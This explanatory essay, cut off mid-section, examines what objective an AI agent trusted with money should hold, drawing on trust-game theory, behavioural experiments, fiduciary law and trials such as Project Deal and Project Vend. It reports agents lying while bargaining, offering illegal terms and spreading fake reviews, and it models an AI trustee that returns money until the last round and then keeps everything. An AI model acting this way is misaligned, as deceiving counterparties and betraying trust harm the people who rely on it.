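# What objective should an AI hold when people must trust it with money or other resources?

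## The choice to be made and the game used to study it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person by logging in to accounts, comparing offers, placing orders and making payments. People who use one for their finances give it money or credit that it could keep, lose or pass to someone else. How well they do depends largely on the agent's objective, which is the quantity it tries to maximize. A developer or company chooses that objective, sometimes without much thought, and the people who bear the risk rarely see it.

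Banks have already detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that several of the largest US banks settled on the same rule within a week in October 2026. They let an outside agent view an account but not move money on its own. The money that agents could move includes roughly $1.6 trillion that customers of just three banks (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo) keep in accounts that earn them nothing, according to a Financial Times figure repeated in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass exodus unlikely any time soon.

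Suppose a user has $10,000 in an account that pays no interest and lets a savings agent move it. One bank offers 4% a year. Another offers 3.5% and also pays a $30 referral fee to the operator, the company that deploys the agent and usually receives what it earns. After a year, the user would earn $400 at the first bank. At the second, the user would earn $350 and the operator $30. Either looks good to someone who was earning nothing, and to notice the missing $50, the user would have to compare rates across every bank, which is the work the agent was supposed to do. The user therefore can't police the choice, so it depends on the agent's objective. The conflict is greater if the user's own bank runs the agent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits* notes that banks have long profited from customers' low-interest accounts. Such a bank gains most when its agent leaves the money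 where it is.

The AI is the user's counterparty, the other side of an exchange, and there are three main candidates for its objective. A self-interested AI maximizes the payoff credited to itself or its operator, whatever the other side gets. An inequity-averse AI maximizes its own payoff minus a penalty for any difference between the two sides' payoffs. A welfare-maximizing AI maximizes a total of all sides' payoffs, possibly with extra weight on whoever is worst off.

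### The trust game

To compare these objectives, we need a situation simple enough to analyze mathematically, in which one side takes a risk and the other can keep the money. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published an experiment with this structure in 1995. They called it the investment game, but most people now call it the trust game. The investor (called the "trustor" or "sender" in some papers) takes the risk of sending money first. The trustee receives it and decides how much to give back.

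In the original experiment, both players started with $10. The investor chose how much of the $10 to pass to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled that amount. The trustee then chose how much to return, if any, and the game ended. Both players were completely anonymous. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, explains that this design ruled out reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, all of which can sustain investment without trust.

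*Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) follows the sociologist James Coleman in listing four conditions that make this a trust situation. The investor acts voluntarily, the trustee acts later, the trustee can abuse trust only if the investor has shown some, and full abuse leaves the investor worse off than if they had sent nothing. The paper adds that trust should increase the total, since otherwise it has little economic point. The referral-fee agent above is a mild case, because its user still ends up ahead. An agent that locked the $10,000 into a product with heavy exit charges would meet the full definition.

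A version with slightly different numbers makes a convenient running example. In each round the investor has 20 units and sends x of them. The amount triples on the way, and the trustee, who starts with nothing, returns y. The payoffs for the round are:

- investor: 20 − x + y
- trustee: 3x − y
- total: 20 + 2x

The return y drops out of the total. Only the investor's decision changes how much there is; the trustee's decision changes who has it.

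Suppose the investor sends 10 and keeps 10. The trustee receives 30 and returns 15. The investor finishes with 10 + 15 = 25, five more than if it had sent nothing, and the trustee finishes with 15. If the trustee had returned nothing, the investor would have finished with 10 and the trustee with 30, for the same total of 40.

| Sent (x) | Returned (y) | Investor | Trustee | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
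| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The investor breaks even when y equals x, that is, when the trustee returns one third of the tripled amount. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, prove a more general rule for an investor who cares only about expected money. The investor multiplies the share the trustee returns by the chance that anything comes back and by the multiplier. If the product is above 1, the investor should send everything, and if it is below 1, nothing. This assumes that sending more doesn't make the trustee less generous. If the trustee returns half the tripled amount, but only half the time, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.75, so the investor should send nothing.

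### One round, ten rounds, or no fixed end

In one-shot play, where the two sides meet only once, a trustee who cares only about money keeps everything, because returning y costs y and brings nothing. An investor who foresees this sends nothing. The investor finishes with 20 and the trustee with 0, when they could have shared 60. Game theorists call this outcome the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

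Repeating the game does not lead selfish players to trust each other if they know which round is the last. In *Biosensor Approach to Psychopathology Classification* (Koshelev, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010), 287 pairs of people played ten rounds of the running example. A selfish trustee would return nothing in round 10, because no later round depends on it, so the investor would send nothing. Both players know this in round 9, and nothing the trustee does then can change round 10. The trustee therefore has no reason to return anything in round 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) also predicts that the investor will send nothing, whether the game is played once or for any known number of rounds.

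The backward argument needs a known last round, so it fails when the end is uncertain. Suppose that after each round the relationship continues for another with probability p, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), so p = 0.9 gives ten on average, as many as in the fixed version. A trustee who keeps everything in one round may lose the investor's 20 units in every later one. If p is high enough, even a selfish trustee does better by returning something. This makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an investor who never sends anything and a trustee who would never return anything are still in equilibrium, however high p is.

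A savings account is closest to the version of the game with an uncertain end, since most people open one with no closing date in mind. But it can quickly become the version with a known end. If an agent reads in the user's email that the account will close on Friday, it is playing a last round, and the user doesn't know that the agent has found out.

People behave partly as the theory predicts. *Trusting Behavior in a Repeated Investment Game* compares playing the game once with playing it for seven rounds. Investors sent more in the repeated game, and trustees returned a larger percentage. Both rose until round 5 and then dropped sharply, and in the last two rounds most trustees returned nothing. Many of these trustees had therefore been returning money at least partly so that investors would keep sending it.

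An uncertain end has been less effective at sustaining trust when players keep changing partners. In *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers* (Duffy, Xie and Lee, 2011), investors faced a new anonymous trustee each round and chose only whether to invest. With no information about the trustee, trust and repayment each occurred only about a third of the time, and it made little difference whether the game had a fixed or open end. Showing investors the trustee's past decisions raised both, and longer records worked best. Records helped even when investors had to pay for them and only about a quarter did, perhaps because trustees couldn't tell which investors had bought one. Goeschl and Jarke state the general condition that a shared future disciplines the trustee only if the investor can observe what the trustee did. In the case above, the user shares a future with the savings agent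 but can't observe what it did.

### How people play it

In the 1995 experiment, 30 of the 32 investors sent money, and five of them sent their whole $10. The average across all 32 was $5.16. Of the 28 trustees whose investor had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing and 12 returned more than the investor had sent. On average, investors ended up about 50 cents worse off, according to EconPort.

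The usual benchmark is *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent 50% of their endowment and trustees returned 37% of the amount available to them. *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015) restates these figures. In the running example, the investor sends 10 and gets back about 11, finishing with roughly 21 while the trustee keeps 19. The investor gains only about one unit by trusting, and a slightly smaller return from the trustee would erase that gain. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) quotes an earlier survey of experiments that put the average return to trusting at around zero.

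A newer and more representative sample gave similar results. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (*The determinants of trust*, 2024) ran the game with 7,236 adults in six rich countries. Senders sent 60% of their money, and trustees returned 34% of what they had available. That amount included 10 units of the trustees' own as well as the tripled transfer, so 34% of it is more money than 34% of the tripled transfer alone.

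A selfish investor might send half, as investors do in this benchmark, if they expect trustees to be generous, but a selfish trustee would not return 37% in an anonymous game that ends immediately. Trustees must therefore have motives other than money, and an experiment by James Cox, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe, separates the possible ones. In one treatment, recipients could not send anything back, yet investors still sent $3.63 on average, against $5.97 in the normal game. In another, trustees gave away $2.06 when their money hadn't come from an investor's transfer, against $4.94 when it had. So a good part of what looks like trust is generosity, while most of what trustees return seems to be reciprocity, the habit of answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with withdrawal or punishment.

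Investors also dislike being cheated, apart from losing the money. In work that the same review covers, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how likely a good outcome would have to be before they took the risk. People required a higher chance when another person would decide the outcome than when a lottery with the same payoffs would. All these figures describe people dealing with people, and they apply only partly to machines, because Johnson and Mislin found that investors send different amounts when their partner is simulated.

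### Lending, investing and what the game leaves out

The game maps directly onto investment. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI (2026)* describes the roles as an investor with $100 and a banker who triples whatever the investor sends, then decides how much to return. For a loan, x is the principal, 3x is what the borrower makes with it, and y is the repayment, which includes interest if y exceeds x. An AI can play either role. A savings agent or fund manager is a trustee, while an AI that grants credit is an investor, with its own or its operator's money at risk. A supplier who ships goods before payment is also an investor.

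There is some evidence that behavior in the game predicts behavior with real loans. In *Using Experimental Economics to Measure Social Capital and Predict Financial Decisions*, Karlan (2005) had 864 members of a Peruvian microcredit program play a version with coins, then checked their accounts a year later. Trustees who had returned more were more likely to have repaid their loans. Investors who had sent more saved less and had more trouble repaying. Karlan suspects that many of these investors were gambling, and they often said "I am going to play" as they handed over the coins. The study gives some support for using the game to measure a trustee's trustworthiness, but the game seems much less reliable as a measure of an investor's trust.

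The game leaves out several things that matter in finance. The tripling is certain and both players see it, whereas a real investment can lose money through nobody's fault. If a user gives a fund-managing agent 10 and gets back 8, the agent may have skimmed the profit or the market may have fallen, and the user can't tell which from the payment. A low y in the game is always a choice, but a real agent can misread a rate or send a transfer twice by mistake, and a user who leaves after every bad result will also leave good agents. The stakes are also constant. A trustee in the running example never faces more than 20 fresh units in a round, so it can't behave well with small sums for a year and then keep the proceeds of a house sale.

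The game excludes contracts and courts by design. This is fairly realistic for small sums, such as $50 of interest, because litigation often costs far more than the transaction is worth, as Duffy and colleagues point out. But someone might well sue over a pension, so in that case the game overstates how exposed the investor is.

The laboratory game also doesn't specify who receives an AI trustee's payoff. A human trustee takes home the 3x − y left at the end of the round, but an AI agent has no such use for money, so the units credited to it belong to someone else, perhaps the operator or even the user who sent them. Until the recipient is specified, "the AI's own payoff" has no definite meaning in any of the three objectives.

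## First step: decide whose gain the AI should count

How an AI trustee's choices affect people in the running example depends on who can spend the 3x − y units it keeps.

- If the operator can, the game works as before, with the operator in the trustee's place.
- If the investor gets them back later, as with the balance of a managed account, the investor's final wealth is (20 − x + y) + (3x − y) = 20 + 2x. The return y no longer matters, and the investor should send all 20.
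- If nobody ever can, every unit the AI keeps is lost. All that people have is the investor's 20 − x + y, which is highest when the AI returns everything.

An instruction to maximize "the AI's own payoff" could therefore set the AI against the investor, align it with the investor or waste money. Benthall and Shekman (2023) observe in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that most AI systems mainly benefit whoever deploys them. Outside the laboratory, then, a "self-interested" AI is usually one that maximizes a company's profit. Whether that is acceptable depends on whom the AI is supposed to work for.

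### The client's agent, the operator's agent and the intermediary

A robo-adviser, a program that picks and manages a client's investments, is the client's agent, so its objective should count the client's gain after fees. The operator has to earn something too, but its earnings shouldn't affect which investments the program picks.

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial of client's agents that the AI developer Anthropic ran among its own staff in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent got instructions drawn from the interview and a budget of $100. The agents then haggled with each other without consulting anyone, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees handed over the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

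Anthropic also ran versions of the market that randomly assigned each person's agent a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. But people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the middle). These agents had no competing interest, and their clients still couldn't tell a good one from a poor one, so they probably wouldn't notice an agent that took a few percent for its operator.

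A lender's chatbot is an operator's agent. It talks to the borrower, but its objective counts the lender's profit. The borrower's gain matters only where it affects that profit, for example because unhappy borrowers leave. Retailers already use agents like this. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and a bot that haggles with shoppers at the fashion retailer ASOS.

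In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions, which told the agent to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling goods below cost, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* concludes that the company would not hire it. The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI "CEO" that set sales targets. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. But the CEO also tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like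 a friend who wants to be nice. Evidently, an operator can tell an agent to make a profit and still get one that partly counts the customer's gain.

An intermediary serves both sides of a deal. According to Fu and colleagues, for instance, the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu has a bargaining agent for negotiations. Buyers and sellers are both the platform's customers, but a lower price helps the buyer and hurts the seller, so telling the agent to "serve the customer" doesn't settle what it should aim for.

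A market simulated by Microsoft researchers illustrates this choice. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), assistant agents order food for consumers from service agents that represent restaurants, while a platform handles search, messages and payments. A consumer's utility is V × F − P. V is the value of the order to the consumer, set at twice the average price, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. If an order usually costs $10, V is $20, so when a suitable meal sells for $10, the consumer gains $10 and the restaurant receives $10 in revenue. At $8, the consumer gains $12 and the restaurant receives $8.

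Each assistant maximizes its own consumer's utility, and the researchers judge the market by the total utility of all consumers. By that measure, the $8 deal is better than the $10 deal. If we add the restaurants' revenue, P cancels out, as y does in the trust game, and the two deals are equally good. But a platform that takes a percentage of each sale gains more from the $10 deal.

A platform that controls how quickly messages arrive could also serve its own interest by selling restaurants a head start, which consumers wouldn't see. This would work as long as agents behave like the models in the simulation, which all tended to accept the first proposal they received. That gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. Newer models may do this less.

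### Loyalty as a rival objective

Self-interest, inequity aversion and welfare maximization all give some weight to the payoff on the AI's own side. Loyalty gives it no weight, so a loyal agent acts only for the client's benefit. The savings agent from the previous section shows the difference, and the table adds a variant in which the referral fee is $60.

| Bank | User gains | Operator gains | Difference | Sum |
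| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4%, no fee | $400 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| 3.5%, $30 fee | $350 | $30 | $320 | $380 |
| 3.5%, $60 fee | $350 | $60 | $290 | $410 |

A loyal agent picks the 4% bank whatever the fee, so the user always gets the $400. A self-interested agent picks the bank that pays the fee. An inequity-averse agent that counts the operator's payoff as its own does the same, because the fee raises that payoff and brings it closer to the user's. An agent that maximizes the sum of the user's and operator's payoffs picks the 4% bank when the fee is $30 but switches when it is $60, because the operator then gains more than the user loses. If the sum also includes the banks' payoffs, interest and fees cancel out and the agent has no reason to prefer either bank.

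*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) defines loyalty as acting in the client's interests without putting one's own or a third party's interests first. An operator can still profit under this definition, for example by charging a flat subscription of $5 a month, which pays it the same whichever bank the agent picks.

Lange also argues that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if it does no harm. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from is in breach even if the venture succeeds. By this standard, the savings agent's operator is in breach as soon as the fee can influence the choice of bank, even in a year when the bank that pays it offers the best rate. A client who can't check outcomes against the alternatives gets little protection from a rule based only on outcomes, which is a reason to accept this standard even if it seems harsh.

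According to Lange, an operator with such a conflict must eliminate it if possible. Otherwise, the operator must neutralize the conflict so that it doesn't shape decisions, or stop the activity if that fails too. The savings agent's operator could eliminate the conflict by refusing referral fees or passing them on to the user. Passing on a $30 fee would make the second bank worth $380 to the user, still less than $400. Passing on a $60 fee would make it worth $410, and a loyal agent would then rightly choose it.

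The operator could instead try to neutralize the conflict by keeping the fees but hiding them from the agent and the team that tunes it. Lange doubts that such separation works when a company optimizes an assistant for a commercial measure such as retention. A human adviser's commission is at least separate from the advice, but the company's interest is part of what produces the assistant's advice. Similarly, a savings agent whose training rewarded referral revenue would already have learned to favor certain banks, so removing the fees from its instructions might change very little.

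### What the law asks of advisers and lenders

A fiduciary has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward another person. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2019), states that an investment adviser is a fiduciary under federal law. *SEC Rules and Guidance for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) adds that the adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, and that the duty is enforceable through the antifraud provisions of the Investment Advisers Act.

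The SEC's interpretation covers advisers registered with the SEC, those registered with a state, and those exempt from registration, so even a small, exempt start-up owes the duty. A firm can't remove the duty by contract either. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *SEC Releases Final Interpretation of the Standard of Conduct* lists terms that the SEC won't permit, including a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary and a blanket waiver of all conflicts of interest.

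The duty falls on the firm, so an adviser can't avoid it by replacing staff with software. Benthall and Shekman likewise argue that organizations with fiduciary duties must design their automated systems to comply with those duties. They suggest that designers establish the context and identify the principals (the people the system must serve) before assessing anyone's interests or writing an objective. They also warn that the law on automated systems is unsettled and following their procedure can't guarantee compliance.

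It is less clear which operators count as advisers. The Advisers Act concerns advice about securities, and an ordinary bank deposit generally isn't one, so the savings agent may well fall outside the Act, even though its user relies on it much as an investor relies on a robo-adviser. Courts can also infer a fiduciary relationship from the facts. Benthall and Shekman mention agents who cultivate trust, present themselves as experts, and have the complete trust of someone who relies on their advice. Lange goes further and argues that a company can take on the duty by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, even if the company denies this in its terms of service. This is a philosopher's argument about how existing doctrine applies, and it's uncertain whether courts will accept it, so neither users nor operators should assume a ruling in their favor.

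An ordinary lender owes a borrower much less than a fiduciary does. It sells a product under a contract, and the general standard for commercial dealings is good faith, which Benthall and Shekman contrast with fiduciary duty. Consumer-credit rules add specific requirements, such as disclosing the cost of the loan, but a lender that follows them can generally pursue its own profit. Suppose someone wants to borrow $10,000 for a year, and the lender's bot quotes 9% while a competitor charges 7%. The bot generally doesn't have to mention the competitor, even though its silence costs the borrower $200. A fiduciary whom the borrower had hired to find a loan would have to disclose the lower rate. The lender has a weaker case for staying silent if its bot introduces itself as the borrower's personal adviser, because that invites the kind of reliance that fiduciary law protects.

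The legal duty of impartiality could guide an agent with several clients. Trustees and company directors under this duty may treat beneficiaries unequally, but not out of self-interest or favoritism. The same duty would forbid a marketplace platform from selling restaurants a head start. It wouldn't determine the right price for a meal, so the platform would still need a way to weigh buyers against sellers, such as total welfare.

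### When a lie would help the client

One employee in Project Deal asked for an agent that would bargain like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent told a colleague's agent that it had walked holes in its boots, and it got a folding bike for $65, down from the $75 first asked. This was a joke among coworkers. But another agent falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects it was playing the role of a person online.

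Neither did any real harm. But suppose the agent buying the bike had falsely said another seller wanted only $50, and the price had dropped to $55. The client would have gained another $10 and the seller lost $10. Loyalty as Lange defines it gives the agent no reason not to lie, and even forbids putting a third party's interests ahead of the client's. A rule to maximize total welfare doesn't clearly forbid the lie either, because the $10 only moves from the seller to the client.

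Benthall and Shekman point out that corporate fiduciaries remain bound by the law, and that breaking it hurts the shareholders through fines, lost revenue and a damaged reputation. But the risk of such losses gives an agent little reason to be honest with the bike's seller, since the expected cost of a small lie that nobody will detect is close to zero. The ban on deception therefore has to be a separate limit. The agent should maximize the client's gain using only honest and lawful actions, with no exception for large gains.

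The agent can still open with a low offer, walk away, and refuse to reveal that the client would pay $100, but it can't claim that the client's limit is $55, even if the client orders it to. Benthall and Shekman distinguish two models of loyalty. In one, the fiduciary obeys the client's directions, and in the other, it uses its own judgment about the client's best interests. Both models describe what the agent owes the client, so neither entitles the client to have the agent defraud a stranger.

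The client may not give up much, either. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. The choice of model mattered more. The same buyer got the same bike for only $38 when a weaker model represented the seller. But Anthropic didn't test lying, and a well-chosen lie might earn the client more.

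Lying also does damage beyond a single deal. Bansal and colleagues gave some restaurants descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings of food poisoning at competitors. An agent that spreads these lies is fully loyal to its restaurant, but if every restaurant's agent did so, buyers' agents would have to ignore all claims of this kind, and a restaurant with a real award could no longer benefit from it.

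Restricting an agent to lawful actions works only if the agent knows the law. In Project Vend, the shop agent and its AI CEO were ready to fix a price in advance for a large January delivery of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shop agent also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

### How people respond to who gets the money

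Who receives an AI's earnings also changes how people treat it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested this with 1,198 people, 899 of whom made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two ways of splitting money, one better for themselves and one more generous to their partner. The partner was passive in one version and had first made a kind or unkind move in the other. The partner was either a person or a machine, and the researchers varied what they said about the machine's earnings.

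| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Sharing rate |
| --- | --- |
| Person | 29.9% |
| Machine, paid to an uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine, paid to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information given | 14.5% |
| Machine, which keeps the earnings | 13.4% |
| Machine, paid to nobody | 9.4% |

The researchers also estimated that people who were ahead would give up about £0.53 to give a human partner another £1, about £0.31 to give it to a machine whose earnings went to a person, and roughly nothing to give it to the other machines. Similarly, people returned kindness when a person stood to gain, even through a machine, but not when nobody did. They disliked being behind about equally with every partner, so people may resent a machine that comes out ahead even if nobody receives its money.

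The programmer's share went to the researchers' own budget, so this treatment is the closest to an AI that earns money for a company. But people might well be less generous to a bank than to a research team, and the experiment didn't include a bank.

When the instructions didn't specify what happened to the machine's earnings, people shared about as little as when the machine kept them. Afterwards, 41.9% of these participants said they believed that nobody got the money, compared with 18.2% of a separate group who read the same instructions but had no money at stake. When they aren't told, people seem to believe whatever makes selfishness easier to justify. Of the 160 earlier experiments that von Schenk and colleagues examined, 132 didn't specify where the machine's earnings went, so they may understate how well people would treat an AI that openly earns for someone.

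Evidence from bargaining is more mixed. Fu and colleagues had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points with another person, with the AI model GPT-5.4 when its points went to nobody, or with GPT-5.4 under a rule that could pass its earnings on to a participant. Students who made the opening offer gave 41.7 points on average to a person and 38.2 to the AI, and the rule barely changed what they gave the AI (38.3). But among students who received offers, the rule raised acceptance of the AI's offers of less than half from 86.0% to 97.6%.

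The second result is weaker than it looks. The students heard only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, not that another person could benefit, so some may have accepted low offers because they thought this would raise their own pay. Each group also had only 26 people, and the main test treated each person's several decisions as independent.

A human beneficiary doesn't fully remove the machine penalty, which is people's tendency to cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same game. In the table above, people still shared less when a machine stood between them and the person who got the money. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, similarly reports that people responded with less trust, fairness and cooperation when an AI made decisions on someone's behalf, although they behaved normally when they weren't sure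 whether an AI was involved. A client who sends an AI agent to negotiate may therefore meet with less trust and cooperation than they would in person.

Being able to talk to the AI may affect people's cooperation more than who receives the AI's gains. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Most played against GPT-5.2, and these players cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could talk to the AI once before play began. With a chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as others did with a human partner.

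## What a self-interested AI does with other people's money

An operator that wants its AI to maximize profit still has to decide how far ahead the AI should look. In the running example, the AI trustee earns 3x − y in each round. If it counts the whole relationship, it maximizes

(3x₁ − y₁) + p(3x₂ − y₂) + p²(3x₃ − y₃) + …

where the subscripts number the rounds and p is the continuation probability. Later payoffs count for less because the relationship may end before the AI can collect them. An operator that also prefers early money to late money can multiply p by a discount factor. If a unit next round is worth 0.9 of a unit now and p is 0.9, the AI acts as if p were 0.81. If its training rewards only the profit from the current conversation, it acts as if p were 0, even with a customer who has come back every week for years.

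This sum doesn't include the investor's payoff. A self-interested AI returns money only to attract more of it later, so its behavior depends on what it expects to happen next.

### If both sides know the last round

In a ten-round game, a self-interested AI has no reason to return anything in round 10, and therefore no reason to return anything in earlier rounds. An investor who foresees this never sends anything. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

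Trust breaks down here because the investor knows the AI's objective and reasons through all ten rounds in advance. Suppose instead that a less suspicious investor sends all 20 units every round and stops for good the first time the AI returns less than 30. Keeping everything in round 1 earns the AI 60 in total. Returning 30 for nine rounds and keeping everything in the tenth earns it 9 × 30 + 60 = 330. The AI therefore returns 30 for nine rounds, and a customer who judged it by those rounds would wrongly expect it to return money in the tenth.

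### If the end is uncertain

Now let the relationship continue with probability p after each round, and let a betrayed investor never invest again. If x and y stay the same, an AI that always returns y expects to earn (3x − y)/(1 − p) in total. If it keeps everything, it gets 3x once. Honest return is worth it when

(3x − y)/(1 − p) ≥ 3x

which simplifies to y ≤ 3px. The AI is willing to return a share of the tripled money no larger than p.

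The investor needs at least x back, and the AI will return that much only if 3px ≥ x, so p must be at least 1/3. If the investor sends all 20 units, an equal split means y = 30, which requires 30 ≤ 60p, or p ≥ 1/2. The table shows three cases with x = 20.

| p | Expected rounds | Most the AI will return | AI's expected total if it returns 30 each round | AI's total if it keeps everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
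| 0.3 | 1.4 | 18 | 43 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 54 | 300 | 60 |

At p = 0.3, the investor would lose 2 units per round even if the AI returned as much as it was willing to, so no deal is possible. At p = 0.5, the AI is indifferent between an equal split and theft. At p = 0.9, it has a strong reason not to steal.

The AI may still be unfair. At p = 0.9, every return from 20 to 54 leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without the relationship, and the AI prefers the low end. Returning 21 each round earns it 390 in expectation, compared with 300 for returning 30, but the investor then gains only one unit per round by trusting. An investor who credibly threatens to leave if the return is below 30 will get 30, and a very tough one could get 54. The investor's demand sets the return in each case, while the condition y ≤ 3px only determines which demands the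 AI would rather meet than walk away from.

The condition is also usually harder to meet in finance, where money rarely triples in a round. If money grows by a factor m instead of 3, the condition becomes y ≤ mpx, and the investor can break even only if p ≥ 1/m. For savings that grow by 4% a round, p has to be at least 0.96. The prospect of future business therefore gives savers little protection against an agent that could take the whole balance, so they rely on law and on banks that hold the money.

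A sudden large stake causes similar trouble. With an equal split, 20 units sent each round and p = 0.9, future rounds are worth 270 units to the AI. If the investor once sends more than 180 units, the AI gains more than 270 by keeping the investor's fair share, so a self-interested AI should keep it even though it loses the investor's future business. A cap on the balance can keep that gain below 270 units.

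### If the investor is unsure what the trustee wants

People often invest even when they know which round is the last. In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered an explanation that works even if most trustees are selfish. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, applies it to a borrower who deals with a series of lenders. Most borrowers prefer to default, but lenders believe that a few would rather repay. A selfish borrower then has a reason to repay the early loans, because one default would reveal that it is selfish and end the lending. As the last round approaches, it has less future credit to lose and defaults more often.

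Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested this with people in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. Each borrower met eight lenders in turn, and every lender could see how the earlier loans had gone. In one version, the experimenters gave 33% of borrowers payoffs that made repaying their best choice, and everyone knew that percentage. The other borrowers earned 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 if they got no loan. A lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 on a default and got 10 for refusing to lend.

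With these payoffs, a loan is worth 40r − 100(1 − r) to a lender who thinks the chance of repayment is r. This exceeds 10 when r is above 11/14, or about 79%. Only honest borrowers repay in round 8, so a lender must be 79% sure that the borrower is honest. In round 7, 62% is enough because selfish borrowers still repay some loans to protect their reputations. The requirement falls by the same factor with each earlier round and reaches 30% in round 4. Since 33% of borrowers are honest, we can predict that lenders will lend freely through round 4. Selfish borrowers should repay every loan in rounds 1 to 3, about 80% of those they get in round 4, 65% in round 5, 58% in round 6, 44% in round 7 and none in round 8.

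Actual play roughly followed this pattern, with defaults becoming more common almost every round. But borrowers repaid more often and for longer than predicted, and lenders occasionally lent to someone who had already defaulted. Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders started with a "homemade" belief that 17% of the borrowers with selfish payoffs would act honestly anyway. In the version above, this would raise a lender's initial confidence from 33% to 44% and delay the first defaults by a round. A homemade belief of about 17% also fit sessions in which the experimenters made 10% of borrowers honest and sessions in which they made none honest.

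The agreement is striking, but Schmidt notes that each estimate used data from only one round. Schmidt also describes a later experiment by Neral and Ochs, who roughly replicated one of Camerer and Weigelt's designs, with similar results, and then reduced what selfish borrowers gained by defaulting. According to the theory, this should have left borrowers' behavior unchanged and made lenders more cautious, but neither prediction held. Schmidt fitted several adjusted versions of the theory to the data from both experiments, and the adjustments each version needed varied across designs. Some of that variation may come from differences between the experiments, since Neral and Ochs used six rounds instead of eight and kept the same lender throughout. The general pattern of good behavior that declines toward the end seems much more reliable than the theory's numerical predictions.

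This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge an AI by its record. In the theory, selfish and honest borrowers behave identically in rounds 1 to 3, so a lender can't use repayments in those rounds to tell them apart. The theory also implies that an operator who convinces everyone that its AI is purely self-interested will destroy this kind of reputation. Lenders would be certain the AI was selfish, so good behavior could not make them think it might be honest, and in a game with a known end, backward induction would apply again.

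Software also fails by accident, and Schmidt's model allows for accidental defaults. If lenders think that some missed payments are mistakes, they can sensibly keep lending to a borrower with a good record who misses one. But near the end of the game, a selfish borrower with a very good record can default on purpose and still expect another loan.

### Lending when borrowers can go elsewhere or keep the capital

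Records matter most when the two sides won't deal with each other again. Brown and Zehnder (2006), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, set up a laboratory credit market where no outside authority enforced repayment. They compared markets with and without a public credit registry, first when borrowers and lenders could not deal with each other repeatedly and then when they could.

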